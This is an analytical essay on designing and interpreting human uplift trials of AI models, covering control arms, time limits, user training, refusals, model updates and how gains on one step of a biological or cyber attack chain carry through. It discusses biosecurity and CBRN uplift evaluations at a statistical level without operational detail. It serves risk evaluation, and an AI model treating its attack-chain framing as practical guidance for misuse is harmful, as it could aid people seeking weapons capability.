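Some developers ask people how long a task would have taken without AI, which is far cheaper than paying a second group to do it unaided. The system card (a developer's report on its own tests) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, describes exercises in which participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. In results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog, thezvi, 13 of 16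 participants in a scenario on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. In a scenario on rare earths, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions (apparently those on bacteriophages) without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, gives more detail about an exercise of the same length. Five biologists, paired with experts in using language models, planned how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Independent graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant specialists from the teams with general microbiologists. This compares two kinds of team that both had the model, and the card describes no team without it. Seven of nine participants rated the task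 impossible without the model, but since there were only five biologists, at least four of the nine were presumably language-model experts, who may never have tried such work unaided.

These figures are people's guesses about what they would do without the model, which a control arm would have measured. Such guesses are unreliable. METR's experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they were judging their own daily work.

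Whether people call a task "impossible within 16 hours" depends partly on the time limit. The description fits both a task that would take 17 hours unaided and one that would take a year. With a limit of 100 hours, fewer people might have called the task impossible, although the model would have been just as useful.

The estimate of 15 days is more informative. Fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, which is 7.5 times the 16 hours allowed, or 3.75 times if two people worked together for those 16 hours and the graders had one person in mind. But the graders were estimating the time needed to reproduce what the teams had submitted, and people without a model would probably have submitted something else. A model can fill a report with literature that nobody would have spent days collecting. According to the passages on thezvi, the model cited work of only shallow relevance, and no report has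 yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days may mean that the newer model saves more useful work, or only that it produces more material.

The exercises still have value. If most participants are right, a control arm limited to 16 hours would score near the minimum, so a sensible comparison would give it more time. A few teams could work without the model for 15 days, submitting their report after 16 hours and again at the end of each week. Graders who did not know which teams had the model would score each version, showing whether and when the teams without it caught up. Planning how to protect crops is a beneficial task, so safety is no obstacle to this comparison.

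Giving people and a model working alone equal hours can still leave them with unequal resources. For one biological modelling task in the Mythos 5.1 card, people had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and an allowance of a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological), estimates that the people received 2 to 10 times the resources. The gap is wider at the prices it cites. A million tokens cost $50, while two to three hours of a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much, before counting the model's hardware. A larger token allowance might have raised the model's score.

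### Choosing and reporting a time limit

The best time limit is the one people face in the target setting. An employer whose staff get two days to write a report should test two days, even if the advantage of AI would vanish over a month. Working hours and calendar time may need separate limits. Active Site's participants had 156 hours of laboratory time, which a full-time worker would use in four weeks, but cells take the same time to grow however many hours people work each day. The participants also could not study the subject at home, as a keen person would.

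Researchers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. Active Site allowed unlimited attempts and supplied the materials, while a person paying for materials might afford only five attempts. Sometimes only the first attempt counts, as when a firm submits a sealed bid. If researchers allow retries and record the result of each attempt, they can later estimate what a stricter limit would have shown. The estimate is only approximate, since people who know they have one attempt will probably take more care over it.

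A pilot of the control arm alone can reveal a floor effect. If the true success rate is 6.6 percent, a pilot of 20 people will produce no more than one success about 62 percent of the time. If it is 18.8 percent, as Active Site's planners assumed, that will happen only about 9 percent of the time. A small pilot would therefore have had a fair chance of exposing the mistake, though it would have had to run for the full eight weeks. Another safeguard, which needs no pilot, is to check the success rate of both arms combined halfway through the trial and extend the trial if the rate is too low. Because nobody sees the arms separately, the organisers cannot extend the trial to favour one of them. They should write the rule down in advance and recruit people who can stay longer.

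Researchers should also publish a progress curve for each arm, showing the share of people who have succeeded by each day, and explain how they treated people who left. In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted people who left as failures. For their curves, they instead assumed that those people would have succeeded at the same pace as the ones who stayed. If people left because they were stuck, the curves are too high. Almost the same number of people in each arm left or missed too many sessions (13 with AI and 12 without), so a large distortion of the comparison is less likely.

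Before the trial, researchers should choose several dates at which to report success rates and name one of them as the main result, so that nobody can pick the most flattering date afterwards. In the invented project above, a manager with a one-month deadline would look at the four-week rates and decide against buying the AI, while one planning for a quarter would look at the twelve-week rates and buy it.

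## Preparing participants, tools and models

More time helps little if people cannot get a useful answer from the model. METR's account of the Active Site trial points out that such trials measure a model's ability together with its users' ability to draw on it. A disappointing result can mean that the model lacked the necessary knowledge, or that it had the knowledge but people asked poor questions, missed the right answer or never tried the feature that would have helped. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because people can get better at using an existing model.

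Elicitation means getting a model to do the best work it can. Users elicit better work by prompting the model well and giving it the right information. Developers and researchers do so by training users, adding tools or building software around the model.

### Separating the model from its users

Three measurements help tell these explanations apart: how well the model does alone, how well ordinary users do with it, and how well trained users do with it. Suppose the researchers in the spreadsheet trial add the two measurements they lack.

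| Who looks for the error | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary workers with the internet | 20% |
| Ordinary workers with the chatbot | 30% |
| Trained workers with the chatbot | 45% |
| The chatbot alone | 60% |

Ordinary workers score 20 percent without the chatbot and 30 percent with it. Trained workers score 45 percent with it, and the chatbot alone scores 60 percent. A study that tested only ordinary workers would underestimate how much the chatbot could help people who had learned to use it, while one that tested only the chatbot would overestimate how much it helps most workers today.

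The course might also teach people about spreadsheets, so a careful trial trains some of the control arm too. If trained workers without the chatbot find the error 26 percent of the time, 6 of the 15 points come from learning about spreadsheets and 9 from better use of the chatbot.

Evidence about trained users is scarce. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants the same four-hour course before random assignment. This kept the arms comparable, but without an untrained group they could not measure the course's effect. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that doctors made better decisions in written cases when they used AI after a tailored course. The study compared the same doctors before and after, so practice with the test may explain part of the gain. It also counted only volunteers who finished both tests, and they were probably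 keener on AI than most doctors.

### Models alone and people with models

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2 percent and novices with models scored 25.3 percent. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the scores were 60.5 and 42.2 percent.

About 83 percent of the novices tried to verify the models' answers, and half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some of the others may have rejected correct answers. But deferring helps only when the model is usually right, and in the laboratory the models' advice on assembling DNA was often wrong.

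On two tests the novices did at least as well as the models. On one, they scored 41.3 percent and the models averaged 41.1 percent. On the other, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

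Members of the public can fall much further short of a model's own performance than these novices did. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain judged medical scenarios. They had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, any source they liked. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using them did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. Some left out symptoms that the chatbot needed, and others received a correct suggestion but did not include it in their answer.

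Doctors might seem better able to use a good answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of 70 clinicians that used a purpose-built version of a chatbot. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed joint and immune diseases. Scoring differed between the trials, so results can be compared only within a row.

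| Participants | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Clinicians with the purpose-built chatbot | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
| Medical students with ChatGPT | 32.4% | 77.5% | Lower than students with AI |

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians wrote poor prompts, or stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested neither explanation. The trial also could not rule out a modest benefit, since the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to +8 points.

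### When a solo score limits what users can reach

On a written task, someone who gives the whole question to the same model in the same set-up and submits the answer unchanged will get the model's solo score. For this kind of user, the solo score is closer to a minimum than a maximum. Few of the people in these trials behaved that way, so the solo score is one they could have reached, but a poor prediction of what they would do.

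People can score higher than a model does alone if they add something of their own. Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of questions correctly and make mistakes independently. At least one is right on 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 percent of questions. A user who always recognises the better answer scores 84 percent, while one who picks at random scores 60 percent. The medical students may have added knowledge that helped them recognise better answers, although the trial used only three cases, which is very few for estimating how well the model performs alone.

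A model's solo score also depends on how the researchers set up the model. Zhang and colleagues gave participants in their longest virology task the central research paper but did not give it to the models they tested alone. They also gave the models no worked examples on the written tests. The models might have scored higher with more help.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to make a decision, and asked for the next step. The two best agents met about 41 percent of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A biologist who could supply such a hint might therefore get much more from an agent than its solo score suggests, but a novice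 would not know which hint to give.

People doing physical work with a model's help may do better or worse than the model's score on written questions. They may drop the sample even with a perfect plan, or learn the technique from a video when the chatbot is bad. The score sets an upper limit on their success only when they depend on the model for a decision they cannot avoid. If the model picks the right materials half the time, and its users can neither notice its mistakes nor find the answer elsewhere, at most half of them can finish.

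### How participants used AI in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues designed their four-hour course to apply to any company's models. It covered how to write prompts, use images and documents, and guard against invented answers. The exercises used topics close to biology but not the trial's own tasks.

Participants with AI then sent an average of 23 messages a day. Their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Forty percent never uploaded an image, even though the course had covered images and a photograph is an obvious way to ask why a sample looks wrong. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Anthropic's Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the tokens.

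Heavier AI use did not clearly predict success at growing cells. The odds ratio was 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data fit both a moderate drop in the odds of success and a near-tripling. The odds ratio for uploading more images was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple rule that more AI use brings more success, and suggest that people may need more skill at prompting than a four-hour course can give.

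Even a precise estimate would not show whether better use would help, because tokens measure how much people used a model, not how well they used it. A participant who describes the problem fully and gets a correct answer uses far fewer tokens than one who spends an afternoon disputing a wrong answer.

People also turn to a chatbot because they are struggling. Suppose that heavy use raises anyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Confident participants, who would succeed 60 percent of the time without the chatbot, rarely use it. Struggling participants, who would succeed 40 percent of the time without it, use it heavily and reach 50 percent. Heavy users then do worse than light users, even though heavy use helps everyone.

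The analysis also covered only one task. More than half of the control arm grew cells without any AI, and the models' instructions for this task were usable without changes. Skilled questioning might matter more on tasks where models often make mistakes. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of an AI arm to show a model every failed sample, then comparing the two halves.

### Why so few people assembled the DNA

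The notebook check described earlier comes from a reanalysis that Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, published in November 2026. It shows how far participants got on the task that the models had handled worst. Before any bench work, participants had to choose matching pieces from a bank of 17 and pick a suitable way to join them. Choosing the pieces only requires analysing data, so the researchers expected models to get it right if people gave them enough context.

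| Stage reached by people with AI | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the correct pieces in their last attempt | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Forty-eight people requested materials but did not succeed. For 31 of them, the last attempt could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan.

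People who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, and so better at the bench work, which means we can't conclude that anyone with a correct plan would have had a 41 percent chance of success. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with the wrong pieces might have failed even with the right ones, and say only that the success rate "could be as high as" 41 percent.

Counting only last attempts may raise the figure further. People who succeeded had no reason to change their plan, so all 12 successes are among the 29. But someone who started with the right pieces, made a mistake in the bench work, blamed the pieces and switched to wrong ones would be counted as having chosen badly and left out of the 29.

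A rough calculation shows how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose a perfect adviser had corrected all 31 faulty plans. If none of the people with those plans could do the bench work, successes would have stayed at 12 of 77, or 16 percent. If they were as capable as the other 29, about 13 more would have succeeded, for a total of 25 of 77, or 32 percent. The control arm's success rate was 18 percent, so with correct advice the AI arm might have finished anywhere from 2 points behind it to 14 points ahead.

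This weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier. When they stopped, more of the unsuccessful participants had an unworkable plan than a workable one. But the claim may still be partly right, since most people with a workable plan also failed. The reanalysis doesn't show how novices would have done on the other laboratory tasks with better advice, or why 17 people never requested any materials.

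The models' wrong answers were a major cause of the bad plans. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A novice who receives such an answer has little reason to ask again.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts much better, which may matter more for novices. If a vague question gets nearly as good an answer as a careful one, ordinary users get more out of the model and training them adds less. The researchers conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. This seems likely, but the evidence so far is about the quality of the advice, and nobody has yet shown that it would help more novices finish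 the task.

### Interfaces, tools and scaffolding

Active Site's participants worked only during their sessions, on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, and reached the models through a special home page. They could switch freely between three companies' models, which is more choice than many people have. But someone used to one chatbot has to work without their saved conversations and standing instructions in such a trial. Zhang and colleagues also gave people a purpose-built tool for using several models. Neither group compared its interface with the ones people normally use, so we don't know how much the unfamiliar software hindered participants.

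The trials with doctors suggest that interface design can matter. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 gained about 2 points. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the clinician and the AI each made an independent diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians gained 7 to 10 points, and their scores did not differ significantly from the AI's. Every clinician in this arrangement saw the model's opinion, including those who would have asked it a poor question or none at all. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive. A firmer test would randomly assign doctors to plain chat or the structured version, using the same model for both.

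Scaffolding is software built around a model that lets it use tools, keep records and work through many steps. It can add abilities that a chat window lacks. The DNA task, for example, required comparing long sequences. Ordinary software does this reliably, but the models in the trial often got it wrong. A model that can run such software and check its answer against the result relies less on guessing.

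METR points out that outside companies may need months to build good scaffolding for a new model, so a trial that starts on release day tests the model when the fewest tools exist for it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate of what people could do with extra scaffolding. A motivated person could wait for better tools and would not need to know how to build them.

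### Refusals and changing models

A model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when models worked alone on their longest virology task. Suppose a model refuses a quarter of the questions and answers 60 percent of the rest correctly. Its score is then 0.75 × 60 = 45 percent, which is the right figure for someone restricted to the public product. If the refused questions are no harder than the others, 60 percent is a better estimate of what the model could do with its safeguards removed. Researchers should report both figures and the share of refusals.

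Refusals were common in RAND's cybersecurity trial, but Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. That figure is based mainly on what participants wrote about their work, so someone who met a refusal, dropped that line of questions and never mentioned it would count as having had no difficulty. Automatic records of each refusal and what the participant did next would be more reliable.

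Companies also change their models without telling anyone. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues began planning a cybersecurity study with a publicly available model that could run code and install extra software. Later, a model with the same name refused requests far more often, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

Suppose a company updates its AI model partway through a trial. The control arm succeeds 20 percent of the time. The AI arm succeeds 30 percent of the time before the update and 15 percent afterwards, because the updated model refuses many requests. If 60 percent of the AI arm takes part before the update, the arm's average success rate is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 15 = 24 percent. The trial would show a gain of 4 percentage points, even though the first version raised the success rate by 10 points and the second lowered it by 5.

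The comparison between the arms can stay valid when a model is updated during the trial. If both arms run over the same period and everyone with AI gets the new version at the same time, access to AI is still randomly assigned. Paskov and colleagues point out that the trial then measures the effect of a changing system rather than a fixed model. Active Site's participants all started together, so they were at the same stage when new models became available in August. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial gained access to Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection. Only 11 percent of them used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

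### From chatbots to agents

A person using a chatbot has to give it all the information and then carry out whatever it recommends, whereas an agent can open the files, run an analysis, check the output and try again. An agent with access to all 17 DNA sequences would not have depended on a novice to paste in the right ones. GovAI also points to early cases in biology in which AI directs the experiments and people do the bench work, and a trial of people asking a chatbot for advice provides little evidence about that arrangement.

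OpenAI's figures for its own research staff show how fast agents are improving. In March 2026, its agents completed without human help 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46 percent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. An eight-week trial that started in March and took five months to analyse would have tested agents that could complete about half as many of these tasks as the agents available when its results were published.

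Users' skills still matter with agents, but they differ from the skills needed for chatbots. TechRadar notes that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to fix. A novice may find it easier to start an agent than to question a chatbot well, but harder to tell whether the agent has succeeded. Agents are also still weak at some of the decisions novices would most like to hand over, such as choosing the next experiment in Reilly and colleagues' test.

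Results from older and newer models are easy to mix up. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that, on a virology test, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. The novices had used models from 2025, so the gap between their score and that of the latest models reflects a year of progress as well as any failure to make full use of the models they had. Only a new trial could show how novices would score with the newer models.

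Some findings from a trial go out of date faster than others. The next model may eliminate failures caused by wrong advice and some of those caused by badly written prompts. Poor manual skill will probably keep causing failures for longer, at least until machines do more of the bench work. A trial that records why each person failed therefore stays useful for longer than one that records only how many did. In the Active Site trial, the finding that few novices assembled the DNA already looks out of date as a guide to current models, but the 17 people who failed despite having a workable plan remain informative.

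### An order of work

Before the main trial, researchers should run a pilot to find out how much people can get from the model. A few skilled AI users and a few ordinary users attempt the tasks, and the model attempts the written parts alone. If the skilled users do far better than the ordinary ones, the training or the interface needs work. If nobody can get a correct answer, the model is probably the limit. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could also act as pilot participants. Agents are an inexpensive way to find confusing instructions and unintended shortcuts, but they may not behave as people would.

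Researchers should next train participants until they can pass a practical test, because hours of teaching do not show what anyone learned. In a suitable test, participants might diagnose a fault in an unfamiliar machine with a model's help. To pass, they would have to give the model a photograph and the relevant details, and catch an error that the researchers had planted in one of the model's answers. Researchers can use the results of the pilot's experienced users to set a reasonable pass mark. They should train and test everyone before random assignment, so that failing the test cannot remove more people from one arm than from the other. If they also want to know about today's ordinary users, they should leave a randomly chosen group untrained.

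Participants should work with the chatbots and devices they already know wherever possible. Some people will bring better tools than others, which makes the AI arm more varied, so researchers need to record what each person used. Sometimes researchers have to supply their own system, for instance because they need a model without its usual safeguards. In that case, everyone can practise with it on unrelated problems for several days before the timed work starts.

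Researchers should also ask the company for a fixed version of the model that will stay available until the trial ends. The report should give the version's exact name and date, its settings, tools, instructions and safeguards. If the company will not promise a fixed version, researchers can ask the model the same questions every day and watch for changes in the answers or the number of refusals. Starting all participants at once also helps, because any change then reaches everyone in the AI arm at the same stage.

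After the trial, researchers can rerun its key steps on newer models. The best steps to rerun are decisions that have a checkable answer and that many participants got wrong, such as choosing the pieces of DNA. Researchers can send the participants' original questions, including the badly written ones, to each new model and count the correct answers. They should stop at the first reply, because the participant's next message depended on the old model's answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes a broader test, with 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw laboratory data. Such tests can cover the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that a beginner would have to interpret.

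These checks are cheap, but they only measure the quality of a model's advice. If a newer model gives correct advice on a step that many people in the trial failed, researchers need new participants to find out whether more people now finish. METR's account suggests that a trial could run continuously when governments need constant evidence, recruiting new people as each model comes out. It also notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so once participants have been recruited, adding another model for them to use is straightforward.

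## Judging whether one measured step represents a motivated actor

Newer models may help more people complete a single step, such as assembling DNA, but governments fear a person who completes the whole chain of steps. A gain on one step matters only if the people who benefit can also complete the others. The gain also has to hold for people who are unpaid and have their own reasons for trying.

### How a gain on one link carries through

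Suppose 1,000 people attempt a project with two links. Half get through link A, and a tenth of those get through link B, so 50 people finish. With AI, the number who get through link A rises from 500 to 750, a risk ratio of 1.5. If the extra 250 people are as good at link B as the original 500, a tenth of them get through it too, and the number who finish rises from 50 to 75, also a ratio of 1.5.

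Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 people can do link B, and that all 100 can do link A without AI. Without AI, 100 people finish. With AI, 750 people get through link A instead of 500, but the extra 250 all fail at link B, so 100 still finish. A trial of link A alone would give a ratio of 1.5 in both cases.

The final effect can also be larger than the effect on link A. If link A was holding back people who were good at everything else, perhaps 40 percent of the extra 250 can do link B. Starting from 50 finishers, the project then gains another 100, a ratio of 3. As long as AI helps only with link A and makes nobody worse, the same formula covers all three cases:

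Finishers with AI = finishers without AI + extra people through link A × the share of them who can do the rest

AI may help with several steps at once. If it multiplies the success rate at each of five independent steps by 1.2, the chance of finishing all five rises by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. A trial of only one step could easily miss the improvement at that step. If 40 percent of people complete the step without AI and 48 percent with it, researchers would need about 600 people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. But if nobody can complete one of the steps, even with AI, nobody finishes, however much AI helps with the others.

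### Following the same people to the next link

Researchers can tell these cases apart by following the same people through both links. In the example where 50 finishers become 75, 10 percent of the people who get through link A also get through link B, with or without AI. In the example where the number stays at 100, that share falls from 20 percent (100/500) without AI to 13 percent (100/750) with it. For this comparison, participants should have AI only for link A, because help with link B could hide the fall.

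A more direct design gives everyone a correct version of what link A produces, including the people who failed to make it, and lets them all attempt link B. The Active Site trial came close to this when the researchers supplied the DNA for producing the harmless virus. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus, so anyone who both assembled the DNA and produced the virus had completed the core sequence. The totals that Hong and colleagues report are therefore enough to work out how the two tasks went together:

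| | Produced the virus, without AI | Produced the virus, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled the DNA | 5 of 14 (36%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Did not assemble the DNA | 4 of 62 (6%) | 10 of 65 (15%) |

The same people tended to succeed at more than one task. Among participants without AI, those who had assembled the DNA were more than five times as likely to produce the virus as those who had not. If success on the three core tasks had been independent, 1.2 percent of the control arm and 2.0 percent of the AI arm would have been expected to complete all three. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The rule about growing cells first explains only part of the gap, since accounting for it raises the predictions to just 2.2 and 2.8 percent.

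This clustering limits how much a gain in DNA assembly would have increased completion of the core sequence. If seven more people in the control arm had assembled the DNA, the number would have risen from 14 to 21, a ratio of 1.5. If those seven had then produced the virus at the same 6 percent rate as the others who failed at DNA assembly, the expected number completing the core sequence would have risen from 5 to about 5.5, a ratio of 1.1. This estimate is probably a little low, because people who nearly assembled the DNA were probably more able than those who never came close. The corresponding rate in the AI arm was higher, at 15 percent, which might mean that AI helped weaker participants produce the virus, but with counts this small the difference could be chance.

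Assumptions about dependence between tasks also affect trial planning. Active Site's planners assumed a correlation of 0.40 between growing cells and producing the virus, which raised the success rate they expected in the control arm from 13 to 18.8 percent. They treated DNA assembly as independent of the other two tasks, but in the control arm its correlation with producing the virus was about 0.35.

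### Volunteers and people with their own aims

Active Site's volunteers attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and could have their DNA samples analysed within a day. Someone attempting a similar project for their own ends would not have this support, but they would also be free of the trial's restrictions, such as the ban on outside help.

| Condition | Volunteers in the trial | Someone with their own aim | Chance of finishing outside the trial | Gain from AI outside the trial |
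|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Fixed tasks, any method | Any route to the end | Higher | Higher if AI helps with a better route |
| Tools | Chatbots from three companies | Any tool they can get | Higher | Probably higher |
| Help | None | Friends, forums or specialists | Higher | Could go either way |
| Time | 156 hours in eight weeks | Months or years | Higher | Could go either way |
| Secrecy | Unnecessary | Constant worry about detection | Lower | Could go either way |
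| Equipment and materials | Supplied | Must obtain them | Lower | Depends on whether AI helps to obtain them |
| Reward | Pay for attending | Only the result | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Most of these differences have a clear effect on the chance of finishing but an unclear effect on the gain from AI. For example, a knowledgeable friend may make a chatbot unnecessary, or may make it more useful by spotting its mistakes.

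Working in a group raises the chance of success much as extra attempts do, because only one member has to be able to do a link. Suppose that 10 percent of people can do a given link without AI and 15 percent can with it. If the members' abilities are independent, a group of five has a 41 percent chance of success without AI and a 56 percent chance with it. The risk ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.4, but the gain from AI grows from 5 percentage points to 15. A group of friends who took the same courses would gain less from working together, because they would tend to get stuck in the same places. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* notes that anyone worried about groups or institutions needs to know how AI helps people who work together, which trials of people working alone do not measure.

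Criminals often don't have to complete every step themselves. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, sorted nine fraud communities on Dread, a darknet forum, into six stages that run from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Of about 51,000 accounts, 72 percent posted in only one stage. Some of their owners may work at other stages without posting about them, but the pattern is consistent with a trade in which specialists buy tools and stolen data from one another. A buyer's chance of completing a step depends more on price and trust than on skill. A trial showing that AI helps novices do that step themselves may therefore be a poor guide to how many frauds succeed, unless AI also makes the service cheaper or removes the need to deal with a seller who might cheat.

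Secrecy can also make AI more or less useful. A volunteer can describe a problem to a chatbot in full, while someone who fears arrest may leave out important details or avoid the best chatbots because the companies that run them monitor for misuse. But a human expert might call the police, so a chatbot may be the only adviser such a person is willing to use.

Motivation is the hardest difference to reproduce. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which people with a little scientific education planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers gave each participant the persona of an attacker, with a life story, a path to radicalisation and a motive. A persona may lead people to consider options they would otherwise have overlooked,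 but it can't make them fear prison or keep them working for a year after their first failure. The researchers also chose the type of weapon and the target, which a real attacker would have to choose.

College students are the most likely participants in laboratory trials, and *Measuring skill-based uplift* assumes that they are already highly motivated. They may want to do a good job, but an hourly wage pays them whether or not they succeed. Researchers could test how much motivation matters by offering a randomly chosen half of each arm a large bonus for finishing the task. If AI helps the people offered the bonus more than the others, trials that pay only for attendance probably understate how much AI helps determined people. A bonus is a poor substitute for the motivation of someone with a grudge, but a trend across two or three bonus sizes would at least show the direction of the error.

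### Whether the Active Site trial understates or overstates real use

One of the trial's organisers writes in METR's account that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Plausible arguments support both views, and the trial's data can test parts of each.

Some people think the study's restrictions make it understate real use, since a determined person could spend longer on the work, look for better tools and ask for help. If commitment brought out the benefits of AI, participants who attended nearly every session should have gained more from it than the rest. In growing cells, their gain was 17 percentage points, compared with 14 for all participants. But for the core sequence, the risk ratio was 0.80 among regular attenders and 0.79 overall, practically no difference. Attendance is also a weak measure of commitment because participants were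 paid to attend.

A determined person would have time to practise with AI, so participants' experience with it provides another test. For each additional standard deviation of reported experience, the odds ratio for AI's effect on growing cells was 43 percent lower. This gives no sign that experienced users gained more, but the confidence interval, from 72 percent lower to 16 percent higher, doesn't rule out a modest advantage. The trial cannot test the rest of the argument, because no participant had a year to work or a colleague to ask.

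The trial could instead overstate the gain from AI, because participants were given a laboratory and never had to join the separate steps into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues say that the results do not show whether they could have done so. Suppose that only one in ten similar people could set up a working laboratory. If AI does not help with that, and if the people who manage it are no better than others at the bench work, the success rate outside the trial would be a tenth of the rate in the trial, both with and without AI. A rise from 6 to 12 percent in the trial would become a rise from 0.6 to 1.2 percent outside it. The trial would then overstate the gain in percentage points by a factor of ten, but its risk ratio would be correct.

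The evidence on whether AI helps people obtain materials and equipment is mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, describes a trial in which five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, planned a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, and the least in acquisition and production. But in chemistry, expert testers named planning for acquisition as one of the model's strengths. Both findings rest on people's opinions of written plans, and the card describes no biology team that worked without the model. Despite the reported uplift at most steps, all five biology plans had critical gaps.

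Both readings can be right, because a trial can overstate success rates while understating the ratio between them. Suppose that the success rate in a trial is 6 percent in both arms. Outside the trial, few people can get a laboratory, but those who do have months to learn how to use AI well, and their success rates are 0.6 percent without it and 1.2 percent with it. The trial would overstate the success rate with AI by a factor of five and miss the doubling. The Active Site trial's success rates are probably too high for real projects. Whether it understates the ratio for determined people is much less certain, and data on people who regularly attended a paid study cannot resolve that question.

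### Attempts that a success rate leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of the success rate would leave out how many people try and how often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of cyberattacks from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

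Suppose 200 attackers each make five attempts a year and 2 percent of attempts succeed, for 20 successes. AI then leaves the success rate unchanged but halves the time an attempt takes, so each attacker makes ten a year. It also makes the work look easy enough to attract another 100 people. There are now 300 × 10 × 0.02 = 60 successes a year. A trial that measured success per attempt would correctly find no effect on that rate, even though successful attacks had tripled.

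Murray and colleagues estimated these factors by asking experts and by prompting language models to act as experts. No single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk across their scenarios. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities of success. Trials are most useful for estimating the probability of success, which experts already find easiest to agree on. A trial can also provide some evidence about attempts if researchers record how long each one takes and how many people give up, but it cannot show how many outsiders would try because of AI.

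### Averages and rare, capable people

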